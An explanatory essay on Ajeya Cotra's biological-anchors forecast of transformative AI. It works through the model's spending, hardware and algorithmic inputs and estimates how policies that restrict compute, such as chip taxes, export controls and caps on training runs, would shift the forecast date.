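# Spending and hardware assumptions in the biological-anchors AI forecast as stand-ins for limits on compute

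## How the biological-anchors model turns compute into a probability

The biological-anchors model is a forecast of the year in which someone could afford the computation needed to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI whose effect on the world would be at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Ajeya Cotra set out the model in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), as a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The human brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible, so quantities from biology, such as the computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood, may hint at how much computation an artificial equivalent would take. These quantities are the "anchors" in the model's name.

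AI researchers call this resource compute and count it in FLOP, floating-point operations such as an addition or a multiplication. The forecast depends on how much compute money can buy, so it can also help us think about a compute restriction, a policy that lowers the compute available for AI below what the market would supply. Cotra did not model such a policy, but her forecast rests on assumptions about how fast spending on training grows, what share of GDP one training run may cost and how fast hardware gets cheaper. Anyone can lower these and get a later date. How useful that date is depends first on what each assumption does in the calculation.

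### The calculation

Developers train an AI model by trial and error: it makes a guess, receives the right answer and adjusts its internal connections, millions of times over. The cost grows with the size of the model and the length of each try. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a plain-language account of Cotra's report, Holden Karnofsky estimates that training a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks where one try takes days or months of thinking would cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than the world's total wealth. Cotra asks when cheaper computation and larger budgets will close that gap.

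Ajeya Cotra treats compute as the main bottleneck, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives some reasons in its 2022 visual summary of her report. Researchers had proposed many successful deep learning methods decades earlier, but these became competitive only once more compute was available. Compute had also grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had improved 44-fold since 2012. Compute also has a unit, which makes it easier to forecast than "data" or "algorithms".

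For a given year, the calculation starts with two numbers: the cost of the most expensive training run and the FLOP that one dollar buys. Their product is the affordable compute. On the other side stands the training requirement, the FLOP needed to train TAI with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knows this number, so Cotra gives it as a probability distribution under each of six hypotheses, the biological anchors, and lets better algorithms lower it year by year. For each anchor she then takes the share of the distribution that lies below the affordable compute, multiplies it by the weight she puts on that anchor, and adds up the results:

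P(t) = Σᵢ wᵢ × Fᵢ( S(t) × H(t) × Aᵢ(t) )

Here S(t) is the cost in dollars of the largest run in year t, and H(t) is FLOP per dollar. Aᵢ(t) is the factor by which algorithmic progress has cut the requirement of anchor i since 2020. Fᵢ(x) is the probability, if anchor i is right, that the 2020 requirement is no more than x FLOP, and wᵢ is the anchor's weight. Dividing the requirement by Aᵢ(t) is equivalent to multiplying the affordable compute by Aᵢ(t). The product inside the bracket is therefore called effective compute, which means FLOP multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year.

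P(t) depends on the budget and the amount of compute a dollar buys only through their product, so halving either one in a given year lowers P(t) by the same amount.

*Transformative AI and Compute*, a research series written at Stanford's Existential Risks Initiative, adds that spending, price-performance and algorithmic progress all follow logistic curves in the model, growing at a roughly constant rate before leveling off. Cotra therefore had to choose a starting level, a growth rate and a limit for each, and anyone modeling a restriction on compute can change any of these.

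P(t) is, strictly, the probability that the compute is affordable, which is a proxy for the probability that TAI can be built. It could be too high because, as Karnofsky points out, a developer also needs researchers, experiments and some way of giving the system an enormous number of tries at the task that matters, and the last of these could turn out to be prohibitively hard. It could also be too low, because someone might find a way to build TAI with much less compute than the brute-force training Cotra has in mind.

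### The six anchors

Under the lifetime anchor, training TAI takes about as much computation as a human brain performs from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor instead uses all the computation done by nervous systems since the first neurons appeared. Cotra estimates this total by assuming that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm.

The remaining anchors start from the brain's processing rate and add an estimate of how much training data a system of that power would need. Epoch AI's summary splits the estimate into parts that multiply:

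requirement = FLOP per subjective second × horizon length × number of data points

A subjective second is the time in which a model processes as much data as a human does in one second. The effective horizon length is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. It may be the length of a sentence for a system that classifies sentences, and could be months for one that runs a research project.

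The short-horizon anchor covers horizon lengths from one subjective second to a thousand (about 17 minutes), the medium-horizon anchor from a thousand to a million (about 12 days), and the long-horizon anchor from a million to a billion (about 32 years). All three estimate the number of parameters (the adjustable connections in the model) from the usual ratio of parameters to processing in present-day neural networks. The genome anchor keeps the brain's processing rate but sets the number of parameters equal to the number of bytes in the human genome, with a horizon of years. Some summaries list four anchors because they count the three neural-network anchors as one hypothesis.

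The table gives the medians and weights in Epoch AI's summary, together with Cotra's assumptions about algorithmic progress. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten.

| Anchor | Median requirement, 2020 algorithms | Weight | Requirement halves every | Largest total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% | 3.5 years | 2 OOMs |
| Short horizon | 10³² FLOP | 15% | 3 years | 2 OOMs |
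| Genome | 10³³ FLOP | 10% | 3 years | 3 OOMs |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% | 2 years | 3 OOMs |
| Long horizon | 10³⁷ FLOP | 20% | 2 years | 4 OOMs |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% | 2 years | 5 OOMs |

The weights add up to 90% because Cotra reserved 10% for the possibility that all six anchors are well below the true requirement. The medians are approximate, and Cotra's text gives a short-horizon figure ten times lower and a long-horizon figure ten times higher.

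Cotra also adjusted the biological estimates. A direct count for the lifetime anchor gives about 10²⁷ FLOP, which Cotra raised partly because human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. The other reason was that such a low figure would have implied a substantial chance of getting TAI from a training run the size of the one for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, and that run had not produced TAI.

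The evolution median is 13 OOMs above the lifetime median, and each anchor has a wide distribution of its own. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* puts the combined span at more than 20 OOMs, and argues that the report should not reduce anyone's uncertainty about dates by much. Epoch AI reports that Cotra regarded the horizon length as the largest source of uncertainty, which is plausible because it ranges from one second to a billion seconds. Because the combined span is so wide, halving the affordable compute, a reduction of 0.3 OOM, changes the probability only a little.

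The algorithmic columns are based mainly on a measurement of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy halved every 13 to 16 months. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar's comparison of the model's inputs with those of a forecasting tournament, quotes Cotra's reasons for assuming slower progress. Image classification is a narrow task with a clear benchmark that large groups can optimise directly. Nobody can optimise directly for TAI, because nobody has trained it yet, so progress has to come through proxies. Cotra also assumed slower progress and lower limits for the anchors that require less compute, reasoning that they leave less room for reductions. She had spent less time on this component than on any other, and the pace she chose proved too slow.

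### What a developer would spend

Cotra defines willingness to spend as the money an actor would pay for the compute used in the most expensive training run in a given year, excluding salaries and failed experiments. She assumes it is $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every 2 years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, with that GDP growing 3% a year.

A billion dollars was a large extrapolation in 2020, when the most expensive run in a published paper, AlphaStar's, cost roughly $1 million according to *Transformative AI and Compute*. Spending would have to double every six months to reach a billion dollars in five years. Cotra thought unpublished runs were probably already 2 to 8 times larger than AlphaStar's, and expected a run of at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and one of at least $80 million by the end of 2021. Hadshar lists Cotra's supporting arguments: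 a 2018 OpenAI analysis had found the largest runs doubling every 3.6 months, companies such as Google had the money, and enthusiasm for deep learning was strong enough for several firms to put a few hundred million dollars into experiments that earned little.

Cotra estimated spending after 2025 by working backwards from 2040. The leading technology companies held about $50–100 billion in cash and had market values about ten times as large. They could perhaps borrow up to half of their market value, and if AI kept improving, their share of the economy would grow. A company could therefore put hundreds of billions of dollars into a project to build TAI by 2040. Cotra put the cost of the whole project at 2 to 10 times the cost of compute for the final training run, and settled on $100 billion for that run. Growing from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 means doubling about every 2.3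 years, so the model's 2-year doubling time is slightly fast.

Hadshar's comparison gives Cotra's doubling time as 2.5 years, but the same page describes her reasoning as a 2-year doubling time until 2040, after which growth slows and eventually matches GDP growth. The two figures seem to describe the same curve, with 2 years as the initial pace and 2.5 years as a single figure for the period from 2025 onwards that partly allows for the slowdown. Cotra reviewed the comparison and agreed that her number could stand for the whole period.

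The spending ceiling is based on past megaprojects. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost around 0.5% of US GDP for about four years. Cotra expected AI to have more economic and strategic value than either, so she allowed up to 1% for up to five years. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* puts 1% of US GDP in 2021 at $233 billion. If that sum grows 3% a year, in line with average US growth over recent decades, spending that doubles every two years from $1 billion reaches it in about 2043, at around $450 billion. Spending growth then falls from about 41% a year to 3%.

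### What a dollar would buy

Cotra's 2020 settings for hardware price-performance assume that one dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, and that one dollar can never buy more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

The halving time is a compromise between two trends. Prices had fallen more slowly in the most recent years than before, and Cotra thought this slower trend was more informative and probably a sign of diminishing returns. But the older, faster trend had lasted much longer and had continued through several changes of technology, so it seemed wrong to her to project the slower trend forward for several times as long as the faster one had lasted. She also cited a recent chip, NVIDIA's A100, which was a big improvement on its predecessor, the V100.

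She checked the next two decades by adding up the separate sources of improvement. *Transformative AI and Compute* lists them:

- more efficient transistors, a factor of about 3;
- chips designed for deep learning, with lower numerical precision and less time lost on moving data, a factor of about 6;
- chipmakers spreading their research costs over more years as designs settle down, a factor of about 2;
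- buyers spreading the purchase price over more years for the same reason, a factor of about 2;
- economies of scale and closer optimisation, a factor of about 2.

Multiplied together, the items give a 144-fold gain in about 20 years, which means the price halves every 2.8 years, a little slower than the rate she adopted. The last three items make compute cheaper precisely when chips stop improving, so a stall in chip design would slow the fall in price without ending it.

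For the more distant future, she relied on technologies that did not yet exist at scale, such as optical computing and three-dimensional circuits, and on what she called unknown unknowns. She assumed the improvement would level off after about 6 OOMs, half as many as the world had seen between the 1960s and the 2020s. At one doubling every 2.5 years, 6 OOMs take fifty years, so the maximum hardly matters before the 2070s.

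In 2022 Cotra raised the starting level for 2025 from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, and both figures are still in use. Hadshar records three corrections. The first estimate used the V100 as its reference chip, although the A100 was 2 to 3 times as powerful. It also used public rental prices, while large companies paid 2 to 3 times less. Finally, it assumed that a training run uses a third of a chip's theoretical speed, but that share had since risen to about half. Multiplying 2.5 for each of the first two corrections by 1.5 for the third gives a factor of about 9.4, which accounts for the whole difference. The change raises FLOP per dollar by nearly one order of magnitude in every year before the curve levels off, but does not change the halving time.

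In a passage that Hadshar quotes, Cotra called these hardware numbers "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all the estimates in the report. She had interviewed no hardware specialists, who might have been able to correct them, and had not read the detailed price forecasts that the semiconductor industry publishes. The horizon length is far more uncertain in absolute terms, but no expert could have told her the answer. She thought the hardware forecast reasonably solid until about 2040 and much less certain after that. She was also cautious about the rest of the model, and described its quantitative estimates as "very much in flux" when she posted the report on the forum LessWrong on 18 September 2020, under the heading *Draft report on AI timelines*.

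### From the inputs to the forecast

In 2050, for example, the model's spending ceiling limits the largest training run to roughly $550 billion. Without the ceiling, doubling every two years would have raised the cost to almost $6 trillion. A dollar buys about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP by then, ten doublings above the 2025 level, so the largest run could use about 2 × 10³² FLOP.

Now compare this with the anchors. Under the medium-horizon anchor, algorithms have used up their full allowance of 3 OOMs, which makes 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP of effective compute against a median requirement of 3 × 10³⁴. More than half of that anchor's 30% therefore counts towards the total. Effective compute under the lifetime anchor exceeds the median about a million times over, so that anchor contributes nearly all of its 5%. Under the evolution anchor it is still at least 4 OOMs short of the median, and the contribution is close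 to nothing. (Cotra's smooth curves bend before they reach their limits, so her totals come out somewhat lower than this arithmetic suggests.)

Between 2025 and 2050, spending grows about 550-fold and FLOP per dollar about 1,000-fold, so the two contribute nearly equally to the forecast's growth in compute. After the ceiling slows spending growth, the forecast depends almost entirely on cheaper hardware. Between 2050 and 2100, spending grows only about fourfold, while FLOP per dollar can still rise more than 2,000-fold before it reaches its maximum.

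With Cotra's best-guess settings from 2020, the model gave about an 8% chance that the compute for TAI would be affordable by 2030, about 46% by 2050 and about 78% by 2100, according to Hadshar. Epoch AI gives 47% for 2050. Cotra set aside 10% for the possibility that TAI requires more compute than any of the six anchors imply, so the total cannot exceed 90%, however much compute becomes affordable.

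Summaries disagree about the median year because some of them round it. The calculated probability crosses 50% in 2052, and *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the report and its critics, gives that year. Cotra stated her median as 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had. Karnofsky also rounded, giving about 50% by 2055.

In August 2022 she brought her median forward to 2040, an overall judgement that only partly reflects changes to the compute side. She had come to think that AI able to automate most AI research, a lower bar than automating science in general, would be enough to set off a transformation, and that short training horizons might suffice for it. Both changes lower the training requirement. The higher starting level for FLOP per dollar also moved the date earlier. The fall in technology shares that year had a small opposite effect, because it made a billion-dollar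 run by 2025 look slightly less likely to her. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later retrospective, describes a date in the 2050s as no longer plausible and places most current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

Cotra warned that the forecast was probably too early in the short run and too late in the long run. Over the next few years, bottlenecks she had not modelled could hold development back. According to Epoch AI's summary, these included regulation, which has no term of its own in the formula. Over many decades, researchers would probably find routes to TAI other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

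## Which policies the three assumptions can represent

In her 2020 report, Cotra says she did not try to model outside events that might halt AI research. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she lists possible regulation among the reasons to expect later dates.

A reader argued in a comment under the update that regulation could matter more than anything the forecast includes. To transform the economy, AI would have to take over much of management and make many decisions without human approval, and the reader doubted that voters, politicians and officials would allow this. Societies accepted cars, aircraft, electricity and computers with few rules at first, but they tightly regulate nuclear power, human cloning and weapons.

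The commenter also thought governments would be able to act. If access to large amounts of compute is a key constraint on AI, as Cotra's model assumes, then AI depends on something governments can control. Chip factories cost billions of dollars before they produce anything, and they would be hard to hide from an international task force. A reader of *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC spent $17 billion on its Fab 18, which opened in 2020, and that the cost of a new factory doubles about every four years. If the world economy doubles only every 25 years, a single factory would cost as much as world GDP by about 2080. Nobody will build that factory, but as long as costs rise faster than the economy, fewer companies can afford the most advanced factories, and regulators have fewer sites to watch.

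The commenter pointed to the precedent of the 2020 lockdowns, which were a more drastic step than limiting the manufacture of one technology. The commenter found it fairly plausible that countries would race to be first instead, but thought this argument was too pessimistic about international coordination. Bertrand Russell once believed that only a world government could keep nations from building and using nuclear weapons, but the commenter thought events had not supported this view. If regulation delayed AI by, for example, 20 years, every forecast that had left regulation out would look bad in hindsight. The commenter accepted that such a forecast misleads nobody if the forecaster openly states that it assumes no such regulation.

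Another reader expected regulation to come too late. This reader argued that people play down each new AI system once they are used to it, so nobody would seriously call for regulation until human-level AI had arrived. The reader added that the technologies governments had regulated successfully had either caused public panic, like nuclear reactors, or were still undeveloped, like human cloning. The reader also thought that politics had become too polarised for a steady policy, as the short-lived pandemic measures showed, and that governments would want the technology for themselves. The commenter answered that pandemic measures had faded in every country except China, so polarisation could not be the main reason, and that rules on manufacturing had historically lasted longer. The commenter predicted that people would try to regulate AI, but was pessimistic about heavy-handed regulation.

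The prediction that nobody would call for serious regulation until it was too late has not held up well. Bernie Sanders and other members of the US Congress have called for moratoriums on data centres, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since October 2022, although those restrictions are directed at China. These examples do not establish whether such measures would delay transformative AI, or by how long.

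*Updating my AI timelines*, a forum post from December 2022, gives its author's personal forecast. The author's model had a median of 2037, and the author was inclined to bet weakly on TAI before 2039 if no coordinated delay or catastrophe intervened. Allowing for delay, catastrophe and a 15% chance of being fundamentally wrong about the subject moved the author's median to about 2047. The author had earlier imagined a regulatory delay of 20 years but now found 3 to 10 years more reasonable. These figures are judgements about regulation in general. Estimating the effect of a particular policy with Cotra's model requires deciding which input the policy changes.

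### Matching policies to inputs

A policy can lower an input's level once, slow its growth, or reduce the limit at which it stops growing. These changes affect the forecast at different times.

| Policy | Change in the model | Gap between restricted and unrestricted compute |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the cost of a training run | Lower spending ceiling | Opens when spending reaches the new ceiling, and stays |
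| Slower building of data centres | Longer doubling time for spending | Widens at first, closes once spending reaches the old ceiling |
| Chip tax or export control | One-off cut in FLOP per dollar | Opens at once and stays about the same |
| Limits on chip factories or their equipment | Longer halving time for the price of compute | Widens every year for decades |
| Limits on chip research | Lower maximum for FLOP per dollar | Opens when prices approach the new limit |

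A limit on the cost of a training run is the easiest policy to represent with the three assumptions. Suppose a government limits the cost to 0.1% of GDP, instead of the 1% maximum Cotra assumed. With her other settings, spending reaches the lower limit in about 2035, at around $35 billion, and the rule has no effect before then. The gap between spending with and without the rule then grows until about 2043, when spending would otherwise have reached 1% of GDP. From then on, the largest run has a tenth of the compute it would have had without the rule.

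A limit in dollars works almost the same way, but a fixed sum does not rise by 3% a year with GDP. A very low limit also requires a lower starting level. Participants in one forum discussion considered a ban on training runs that cost more than $10 million, a hundredth of what Cotra assumed for 2025. One of them weakly guessed that this would make advanced AI arrive slightly sooner, by turning researchers towards better algorithms. Under any dollar limit, developers can still use more compute each year, because a dollar buys more of it.

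Data-centre moratoriums are harder to represent. Existing data centres would keep operating, and their owners could install newer chips, give a larger share of their capacity to a single training run, or let a run go on for longer. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* points out that Cotra's model ignores the length of training runs. But construction matters more than it used to. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes how developers once rented small amounts of compute, then had to buy tens of thousands of chips through long negotiations, and now need new data centres and more chip factories to grow further, with each step taking longer than the last. A moratorium or a slow permit process would add to these lead times, so the closest equivalent in the model is slower growth in spending.

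If spending doubled every three years instead of every two, as Cotra assumed, the largest training run in 2043 would cost about $58 billion, compared with roughly $440 billion in the original forecast. But spending would still reach the ceiling of 1% of GDP, about ten years later than in the original forecast, and the difference would then disappear. Representing a permanent ban on new data centres therefore requires lowering the ceiling as well.

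### Taxes and export controls

A chip tax reduces FLOP per dollar once, after which hardware improves at the same rate as before. A 100% tax would cut FLOP per dollar by somewhat less than half, because developers also pay for electricity and buildings. The model treats willingness to spend as a fixed sum of money, but a company that expected large profits from AI might raise its budget to cover part of the tax. The largest training run would then shrink by less than calculated.

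Readers of *Updating my AI timelines* disagreed about how much such a tax would achieve. One had predicted that regulation would delay the broad use of AI without much effect on when AI could first cause a catastrophe. Another was surprised, because a tax on GPUs, the chips that developers use to train most AI models, would clearly lengthen timelines. The first reader replied that the prediction was about rules on deployment, and that rules to slow the development of dangerous AI would delay it but would be much harder to bring about.

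A participant in the thread, when asked what tax would cause a delay of even one year, said that the answer depended on the unknown rate of algorithmic progress. Another reader estimated that a global 100% surtax on AI chips would cause a delay of only months, because effective compute was doubling more than once a year. Someone asked where that rate came from and whether it described the largest runs or all the compute in the world.

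For the largest runs, Cotra's settings imply a similar rate. Rising spending, cheaper hardware and better algorithms together double effective compute every 9 to 10 months, depending on the anchor. A tax that halves FLOP per dollar removes one doubling, so it causes a delay of months as long as spending is still growing quickly. The same tax would cause a longer delay in the 2040s, when spending has reached its ceiling and only cheaper hardware and any remaining algorithmic progress can make up the loss.

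One participant in the thread also thought it "not implausible", with a probability above 10%, that governments would limit the production and use of GPUs so severely that the largest actors had less than 1% of the effective compute they would have had in a free market. No government has ever imposed such controls, but the participant thought them justified if AI proved both transformative and highly dangerous. Such controls might also slow algorithmic research, which needs compute for experiments. In the model, a 99% cut is 2 OOMs, or 6.6 doublings, which developers would need about five years to make up at the pace just described. The two sides of the exchange are therefore compatible, since taxing chips does lengthen timelines, but the effect of a tax that only doubles the price is small compared with the growth it has to offset.

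One reader hoped that slowing hardware and algorithms together might achieve more than the sum of their separate effects, because effective compute is their product. The reader then withdrew the idea as applied to taxes, reasoning that a tax shifts the growth curve to the right without making it less steep. This is correct for one-off cuts, because halving both factors sets effective compute back by two doublings, the same as the total from halving each separately.

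When policies slow the growth of both spending and hardware, the combined delay is longer than the sum of the separate delays. Suppose TAI needs ten more doublings of compute, which take about 11 years at Cotra's growth rates for spending and hardware. Halving the growth rate of spending adds 4.3 years, and halving that of hardware adds 3.2. Halving both adds 11 years rather than 7.5, because neither factor still grows at its original rate.

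Export controls also reduce FLOP per dollar, but only for some buyers. According to *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, the Biden administration restricted exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and expanded the rules in October 2023 and December 2024. A buyer who can no longer get the best chips legally has to use weaker ones or pay smugglers more for the best ones, and either way gets less compute per dollar.

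*America's plan to control global AI* describes a broader US scheme that would have divided the world into three groups. Close allies and friendly countries such as Norway and Ireland could buy chips with few controls, China and some others faced very strict restrictions, and a large group in between could buy chips under complex conditions. Cotra's model has one figure for FLOP per dollar for the whole world, so it would need a separate figure for each group to represent this scheme. It would also need a way to represent conditions unrelated to price, such as requiring a country to detach its data centres from Chinese technology, which the United States had already demanded of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

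### Limits on making chips

A government can also intervene earlier, by limiting chip factories or the machines inside them. The US controls on chipmaking equipment, for example, don't restrict existing chips but make it harder for Chinese manufacturers to produce better and cheaper ones, so in the model the price of compute halves more slowly. If the halving time were 5 years, twice Cotra's figure, a dollar would buy 32 times as much compute in 2050 as in 2025, compared with about 1,000 times in her forecast.

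Such controls act slowly. A contributor to one forum discussion estimated that controls on AI chips take 1 to 2 years to affect AI systems, since buyers need 6 to 12 months to obtain and install the chips and developers need another 6 to 18 months to build a model with them. Controls on equipment take several years longer, because chipmakers can keep using the machines they have. The contributor cited SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker, which has had no access since 2019 to the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The effect on its chips was apparent by 2023. Lowering the hardware inputs from the day a law passes will therefore overstate the law's early effect.

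*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* uses this lag to argue that a policy on chip production would come too late to affect advanced AI if it is close, and that if it is far off, a country gains more by putting AI to good use than by controlling production. After an exchange with Erich Grunewald in the comments, the post's author conceded that export controls on chips probably would matter, but did not say the same of production policy. The distinction makes sense given the estimates above, because controls on finished chips take effect years sooner. With a median around 2050, as in Cotra's original forecast, either policy would have had time to take effect.

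Factory limits are also awkward to express as a price. In the model, a developer with enough money can buy any amount of compute at the going rate. If governments limited the number of factories, chip supply would be limited, and doubling the budget for a training run would partly push up chip prices. A longer halving time captures the average effect on cost but leaves out this shortage.

A lower maximum for FLOP per dollar can represent limits on chip research, because Cotra based the maximum partly on technologies that did not yet exist at scale. A ban on developing those technologies would not change today's chips or their gradual improvement, so it would have an effect only once existing methods could no longer improve chips.

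### Limits on the FLOP of a training run

Some policies limit the number of operations in a training run, whatever the run costs. This is awkward for the model because FLOP is the product of two of its inputs. If the limit is C, then

S(t) × H(t) ≤ C, and so S(t) ≤ C / H(t).

To match a fixed limit on compute per run, the amount a developer may spend on a run has to fall as fast as the compute a dollar buys grows. With Cotra's 2020 hardware settings, a run at a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $250 million in 2025, about $4 million in 2040 and about $240,000 in 2050. No setting of the spending ceiling reproduces this decline, because the ceiling is a share of GDP and GDP grows.

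Lowering the ceiling to match the cost in 2025 would understate the rule's strength, because by 2050 a run under that ceiling could use more than 1,000 times as much compute as the rule permits. Under the actual limit, only better algorithms can raise effective compute. For the lifetime anchor, the least demanding of the six, they can raise it by at most 2 OOMs, to 10²⁸ FLOP, which is that anchor's median requirement. The lifetime anchor would therefore add about half of its 5% weight to the forecast probability, and the other anchors, which remain at least 4 OOMs out of reach, would add almost nothing. A fixed limit that everyone obeyed would thus keep the probability at a few percent indefinitely.

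The model can represent a limit on compute that rises quickly enough. Participants in one forum discussion considered a proposal to let the permitted compute double every 18 months. If the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, the permitted cost of a run grows by about 20% a year, which the model can represent as spending that doubles every 3.75 years. But this translation holds only if the hardware forecast is correct. If prices fell faster than Cotra expected, the model would show developers using more compute than the law allows.

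Cheaper compute also makes a fixed limit harder to enforce. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that more people can afford a run of any given size as hardware price-performance improves. Better algorithms also reduce the number of operations needed for a given ability. In one of their examples, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A regulator who started with a handful of companies would eventually have to monitor small firms and individuals too. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, which analyzes policies that hold training compute down, notes that monitoring every run above 10²⁶ FLOP is much easier than monitoring every run above 10²⁰, and that any threshold becomes harder to monitor as the world's total compute grows.

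### Borders, evasion and repeal

Cotra's forecast is about the most expensive training run anywhere. If j stands for a country, the affordable compute is the largest value of S_j(t) × H_j(t) across countries. A policy that restricts one country changes this value only if that country's developers have the largest runs. US export controls can halve or quarter the compute a Chinese developer gets per dollar without changing the forecast, as long as American companies have the largest runs.

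A rule that binds only the leading country delays TAI by no more than that country's lead, because the next country then takes over, and by less if companies or money move abroad. AI Impacts warns that very strict US rules could prompt the leading developers to try to leave, and that even if they had to stay, American companies could quickly become irrelevant, along with the rules. A reader in the GPU-tax thread worried that companies in countries that declined to adopt the tax could design their own AI accelerators, which are simpler than GPUs. The reader's example was Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency-mining chips that had already moved into AI.

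To account for evasion inside a country, it is better to calculate the forecast with and without the restriction, and weight the two results by the chance that it holds, than to assume a milder restriction. Lowering a 99% cut to 90%, for example, would be reasonable if every developer evaded the restriction a little. But if one developer evades it entirely, that developer has the largest run and the restriction has no effect on the forecast.

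A policy may also end. According to AI Impacts, a ceiling on training compute might suddenly disappear if a government lets the law expire, a court strikes it down, or a legislature changes its mind after news of a rival's progress. Developers could then scale up quickly into the unused room for growth, which researchers call an overhang. AI Impacts contrasts two simplified accounts of what happens next. In one, developers catch up to where they would have been without the pause. In the other, they resume their old rate of growth from where they stopped and never make up the lost time.

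In Cotra's formula, the probability for a given year depends only on spending, hardware and algorithms in that year. If a policy is repealed in 2040 and these inputs return to their original path, the forecast for 2041 is the same as if the policy had never existed. AI Impacts expects part of the policy's effect to last. A developer who has already trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP will make better use of 10²⁸, and successful models bring in the revenue, investment and staff needed for larger ones. A long restriction would interrupt both processes, so the formula probably understates the lasting effect of a policy that is later repealed.

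The size of the rebound also depends on the kind of policy. AI Impacts regards a cap on training runs as the clearest case of a possible overhang and says that raising the cost of compute does not create one. This is right while the higher cost lasts, but if a government suddenly repealed a 100% chip tax, developers could buy up to twice as much compute with the same money, which would be a small overhang. Limits on chip factories, once lifted, leave less room for a sudden jump because someone has to build the missing factories first.

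### Compute outside the final training run

Willingness to spend covers only the final training run, but developers also use chips for experiments and for running finished models. A chip tax makes all three uses more expensive, while a cap on training runs affects only the final run. Both policies may produce the same figure in Cotra's formula in a given year, even though developers under the cap could still run as many experiments below the limit as they could afford.

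The compute used to run models matters because TAI is defined by its effect on the world, which depends partly on how many copies are running. One reader of the AI Impacts analysis estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 GPUs but could run a copy on about 8. On those figures, the training hardware could run more than 1,000 copies at once. A limit on the size of training runs would leave that capacity in place, which a developer could use to get more work out of a weaker model.

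The formula also leaves out rules on deployment. The comment on Cotra's update began with the question of whether society would let AI make management decisions, and a government could forbid that without restricting any chips. Such a law could delay a transformation of the economy by years, but the model's probability would stay the same because developers could still afford the training run.

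## How many years of delay each change produces

Restricting compute delays the year when developers can afford any given amount of it. Cotra published probabilities and a median date, but she did not work out how many years of delay a lower input would cause. The delays below come from new arithmetic on her 2020 settings, simplified enough to repeat on a pocket calculator.

The calculation starts from the effective compute that the largest training run would reach in some year, say 2050, without a restriction. The delay is how many years later the largest run reaches that amount under the restriction. If TAI needs exactly that much, the restriction postpones the year TAI becomes affordable by the same number of years.

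### The delay rule

Effective compute is a product of factors, so their logarithms add. A factor that doubles every d years grows by log₁₀(2)/d, or about 0.301/d, orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, so growth in every factor can be measured in the same unit.

| Input | Cotra's setting | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending below the ceiling | doubles every 2 years | 0.151 |
| Spending at the ceiling | grows 3% a year with GDP | 0.013 |
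| Hardware price-performance | price halves every 2.5 years | 0.120 |
| Algorithms | requirement halves every 3 years | 0.100 |

Cotra set a separate halving time for each anchor's algorithms, but for simplicity the first round of cases uses 3 years for all of them.

Effective compute grows by 0.371 orders of magnitude a year until spending reaches the ceiling in about 2043, and by 0.234 a year after that. A tenfold increase therefore takes 2.7 years before 2043 and 4.3 years afterwards.

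Now suppose that a restriction leaves the largest run L OOMs short in the year when it would otherwise have reached the target. Developers have to make up the shortfall at the rate at which effective compute still grows under the restriction, which we can call g′. The delay is therefore

D = L / g′

If g′ changes before developers have caught up, the rule has to be applied to each period in turn. A policy can cause a long delay either by removing a lot of compute or by leaving little growth to replace it.

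### The cases for 2050

Between 2025 and 2050, spending in Cotra's forecast grows by 2.74 OOMs and hardware price-performance by 3.01. Algorithmic progress adds 2.51 OOMs at the 3-year halving time. In each case below, the restriction starts in 2025 and the forecast's other assumptions stay the same.

Lowering the spending ceiling from 1% of GDP to 0.1% makes the largest run in 2050 ten times smaller, a loss (L) of one order of magnitude (OOM). Spending at the lower ceiling still grows with GDP, and hardware and algorithms improve as before, which leaves growth of 0.234 OOMs a year. The delay is therefore 1/0.234, or 4.3 years.

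If spending doubles every 4 years instead of every 2, it grows by 1.88 OOMs by 2050, which is 0.86 OOMs less than in the original forecast. By then, spending in the original forecast has almost stopped growing, but the slower-growing spending is still well below the ceiling and keeps growing by 0.075 OOMs a year. Hardware and algorithms bring total growth to 0.296 OOMs a year, so developers make up the shortfall in 2.9 years.

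A permanent spending freeze at $1 billion removes the full 2.74 OOMs. Hardware and algorithms, improving at 0.221 OOMs a year, take 12.4 years to make up the difference. The ban on runs above $10 million that some forum participants considered would remove another 2 OOMs and bring the delay to about 21 years.

If the price of compute halves every 5 years instead of every 2.5, compute is 1.51 OOMs lower by 2050 and grows by 0.173 OOMs a year, so the delay is 8.7 years. If price-performance stops improving, compute is 3.01 OOMs lower and grows by 0.113 OOMs a year, so the delay is 26.6 years. Freezing both spending and price-performance produces a delay of 57 years, compared with 39 for the two separate delays added together.

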